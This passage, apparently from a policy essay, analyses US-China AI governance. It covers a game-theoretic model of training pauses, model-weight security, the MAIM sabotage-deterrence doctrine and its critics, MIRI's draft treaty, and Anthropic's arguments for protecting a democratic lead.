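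These figures assume that the follower doesn't respond to better security by doing more research of its own. Gan compares followers that all start six months behind and move at the same initial speed, but rely on diffusion to different degrees. A rival that has learned to rely less on American ideas is more dangerous during a pause. If diffusion provides 41 per cent of its progress instead of 81 per cent, it catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12, and cooperation works only until month 2.5.

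Diffusion is also a poor description of stolen weights, because it represents a steady flow of knowledge, while a thief who copies the leader's halted model closes the whole gap at once. The catch-up time then falls to zero, and under Gan's main assumptions no amount of monitoring can deter a secret advance. Weight security would help a pause mainly by preventing this sudden catch-up, which the calculation with δ leaves out.

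Security also affects the cost of monitoring. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and notes that the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe lies outside his model. If governments also counted the secrets they might lose to inspectors, the cost would rise, and an increase of about three-quarters would prevent an agreement from starting. Equipment that both sides trusted not to leak would lower the cost again. On these numbers, rivals who wanted a longer pause and could already protect their model weights would do better to work on trusted monitoring than to spend the same effort on keeping ideas secret.

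### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals have good reason to do so, because the state could dominate them if the project works, and everyone is in danger if the state loses control of it.

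Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. A state could start by spying, then tamper quietly with a training run, then launch a cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough transparency for rivals to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance. They also want to keep weights and chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

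MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an obvious attack, while MAIM requires a state to detect a secret project and strike before it is finished. The threat therefore depends on how good the state's intelligence gathering is. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies may watch the wrong signs, such as the number of chips, and miss a better method, or progress may be too fast for anyone to react. Closer surveillance of a rival's projects could itself make conflict more likely.

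David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat also lacks a usable red line. The most natural one is when AI systems begin to improve themselves without human help, but a state might detect that too late, and its rival might not know in advance what would provoke an attack. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage is certain enough to deter anyone. Unlike a bombed missile silo, a sabotaged AI project can resume elsewhere if the developer has a backup of its model.

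Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think deterrence can work without certainty or a perfectly clear threshold, as it did in the Cold War, and that states can make their red lines clearer by talking. A project big enough to threaten other powers needs many people and a lot of hardware, which gives foreign intelligence services many ways to gain access. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the alternatives, an unrestrained race or a treaty that nobody can yet verify, are worse.

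The reply is more convincing about whether states can detect large AI projects than about whether sabotage would deter them. A huge data centre is hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. But covert sabotage deters only if the victim recognises it, and a developer whose training run fails may blame a bug. To make sure the sabotage was recognised, a state would have to admit it or attack more openly, and either could start a wider conflict.

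### Joint hardening against mutual sabotage

MAIM and joint security conflict most at the top of RAND's security scale. At SL3, a government can keep out criminals without making its projects immune to its main rival. If the United States and China helped each other reach SL5, each would lose much of its ability to monitor the other's projects and most of its ways to disrupt them covertly.

Some of the threat would remain, because an isolated network and a cap on outgoing data would not protect a power line from a missile. But a government that could once have spoiled a training run in secret would have to choose between attacking openly and doing nothing. Its threat would be less believable, and carrying it out would be more dangerous.

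The two governments could try to protect the weights from copying while leaving the machines easy to stop. MIRI's researchers mention one way to do this, though they leave it out of the treaty text. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips. In theory, this would allow sabotage without making theft easier. But China suspects that American chips contain hidden off switches and is unlikely to agree to have them installed, and few American generals would welcome Chinese switches either.

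The draft agreement is less of an alternative to MAIM than it seems, because it also ultimately relies on sabotage. It would gather chips in known places partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. Its advantage over MAIM is that it sets a numerical limit and a procedure for judging evidence, which would answer some of the objections about red lines. But it shares MAIM's weakness that the better each country protects its data centres, the less its rival can rely on being able to sabotage them. Inspections would have to supply the information that spies could no longer gather, and be in place before the data centres were fully hardened.

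### Limits, a substitute for limits, or a protected lead

MIRI's researchers outline a path to binding limits that starts with cooperation. The two governments would first open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems without revealing weights or algorithms, and warn each other of large training runs. Later they would test ways to verify how chips are used, and only then adopt the limits. This order makes technical sense because a cap that nobody can check is worth little. But it depends on the governments still wanting to take the later steps after completing the early ones.

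The two governments might cooperate on security without ever agreeing to limit training. R Street, which supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits, would prefer that outcome. Fear of theft also gives a leading country a reason to doubt that racing is worthwhile, since its rival may get the results for much less than they cost. Good security removes that doubt, so it could make both governments more willing to build the next model.

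A third group wants the leading country to use security to protect its lead, which would give it time to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies accept outside evaluators on their premises, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the need to slow down and promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

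In December 2025 Anthropic's representative told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would be only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Decoder also reports that in a June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them.

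Gan's model offers this view some support. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the longest it can without being overtaken, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. Halving diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months and lowers the risk to 18 per cent. But these figures assume that once the leader reaches the most advanced AI in the model, it can make the follower's project harmless. If it can't, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader alone is 94 per cent, because the follower carries on at full speed. The case for protecting a lead therefore depends heavily on the leader eventually gaining this power over its rival, which is what the rival fears.

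A joint pause can also last longer. In the model, a 24-month pause reduces the risk to 7 per cent, or to 79 per cent if the follower's project still has to run to completion. All of these numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a single country racing ahead faces a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure many researchers would call far too high.

Beijing objects to being contained. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes both exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Amodei's coalition would be such a group. China also wants the United Nations to take the leading role, whereas MIRI's treaty would give the decisive votes to Washington and Beijing. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on Amodei's June essay looks for the commercial interests and political considerations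 behind Anthropic's positions. The commentary is academic, not official policy, but its point about interests is fair. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

China's other difficulty is that a pause would keep it in second place. This should worry Washington too, because in Gan's model the country with less to gain from an agreement is more tempted to break it. Cooperation fails at month 18.9 if each country expects half of the control after a renewed race, at month 10.8 if the leader expects 55 per cent, and at month 25.7 if the follower does. Better American security could both slow a Chinese breakout and improve America's chances in a race, though Gan points out that his model does not connect the two effects. To get China to keep to a pause, the United States might therefore have to offer it something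 in return for staying behind, such as access to chips under joint monitoring, which Anthropic's policy is designed to deny.
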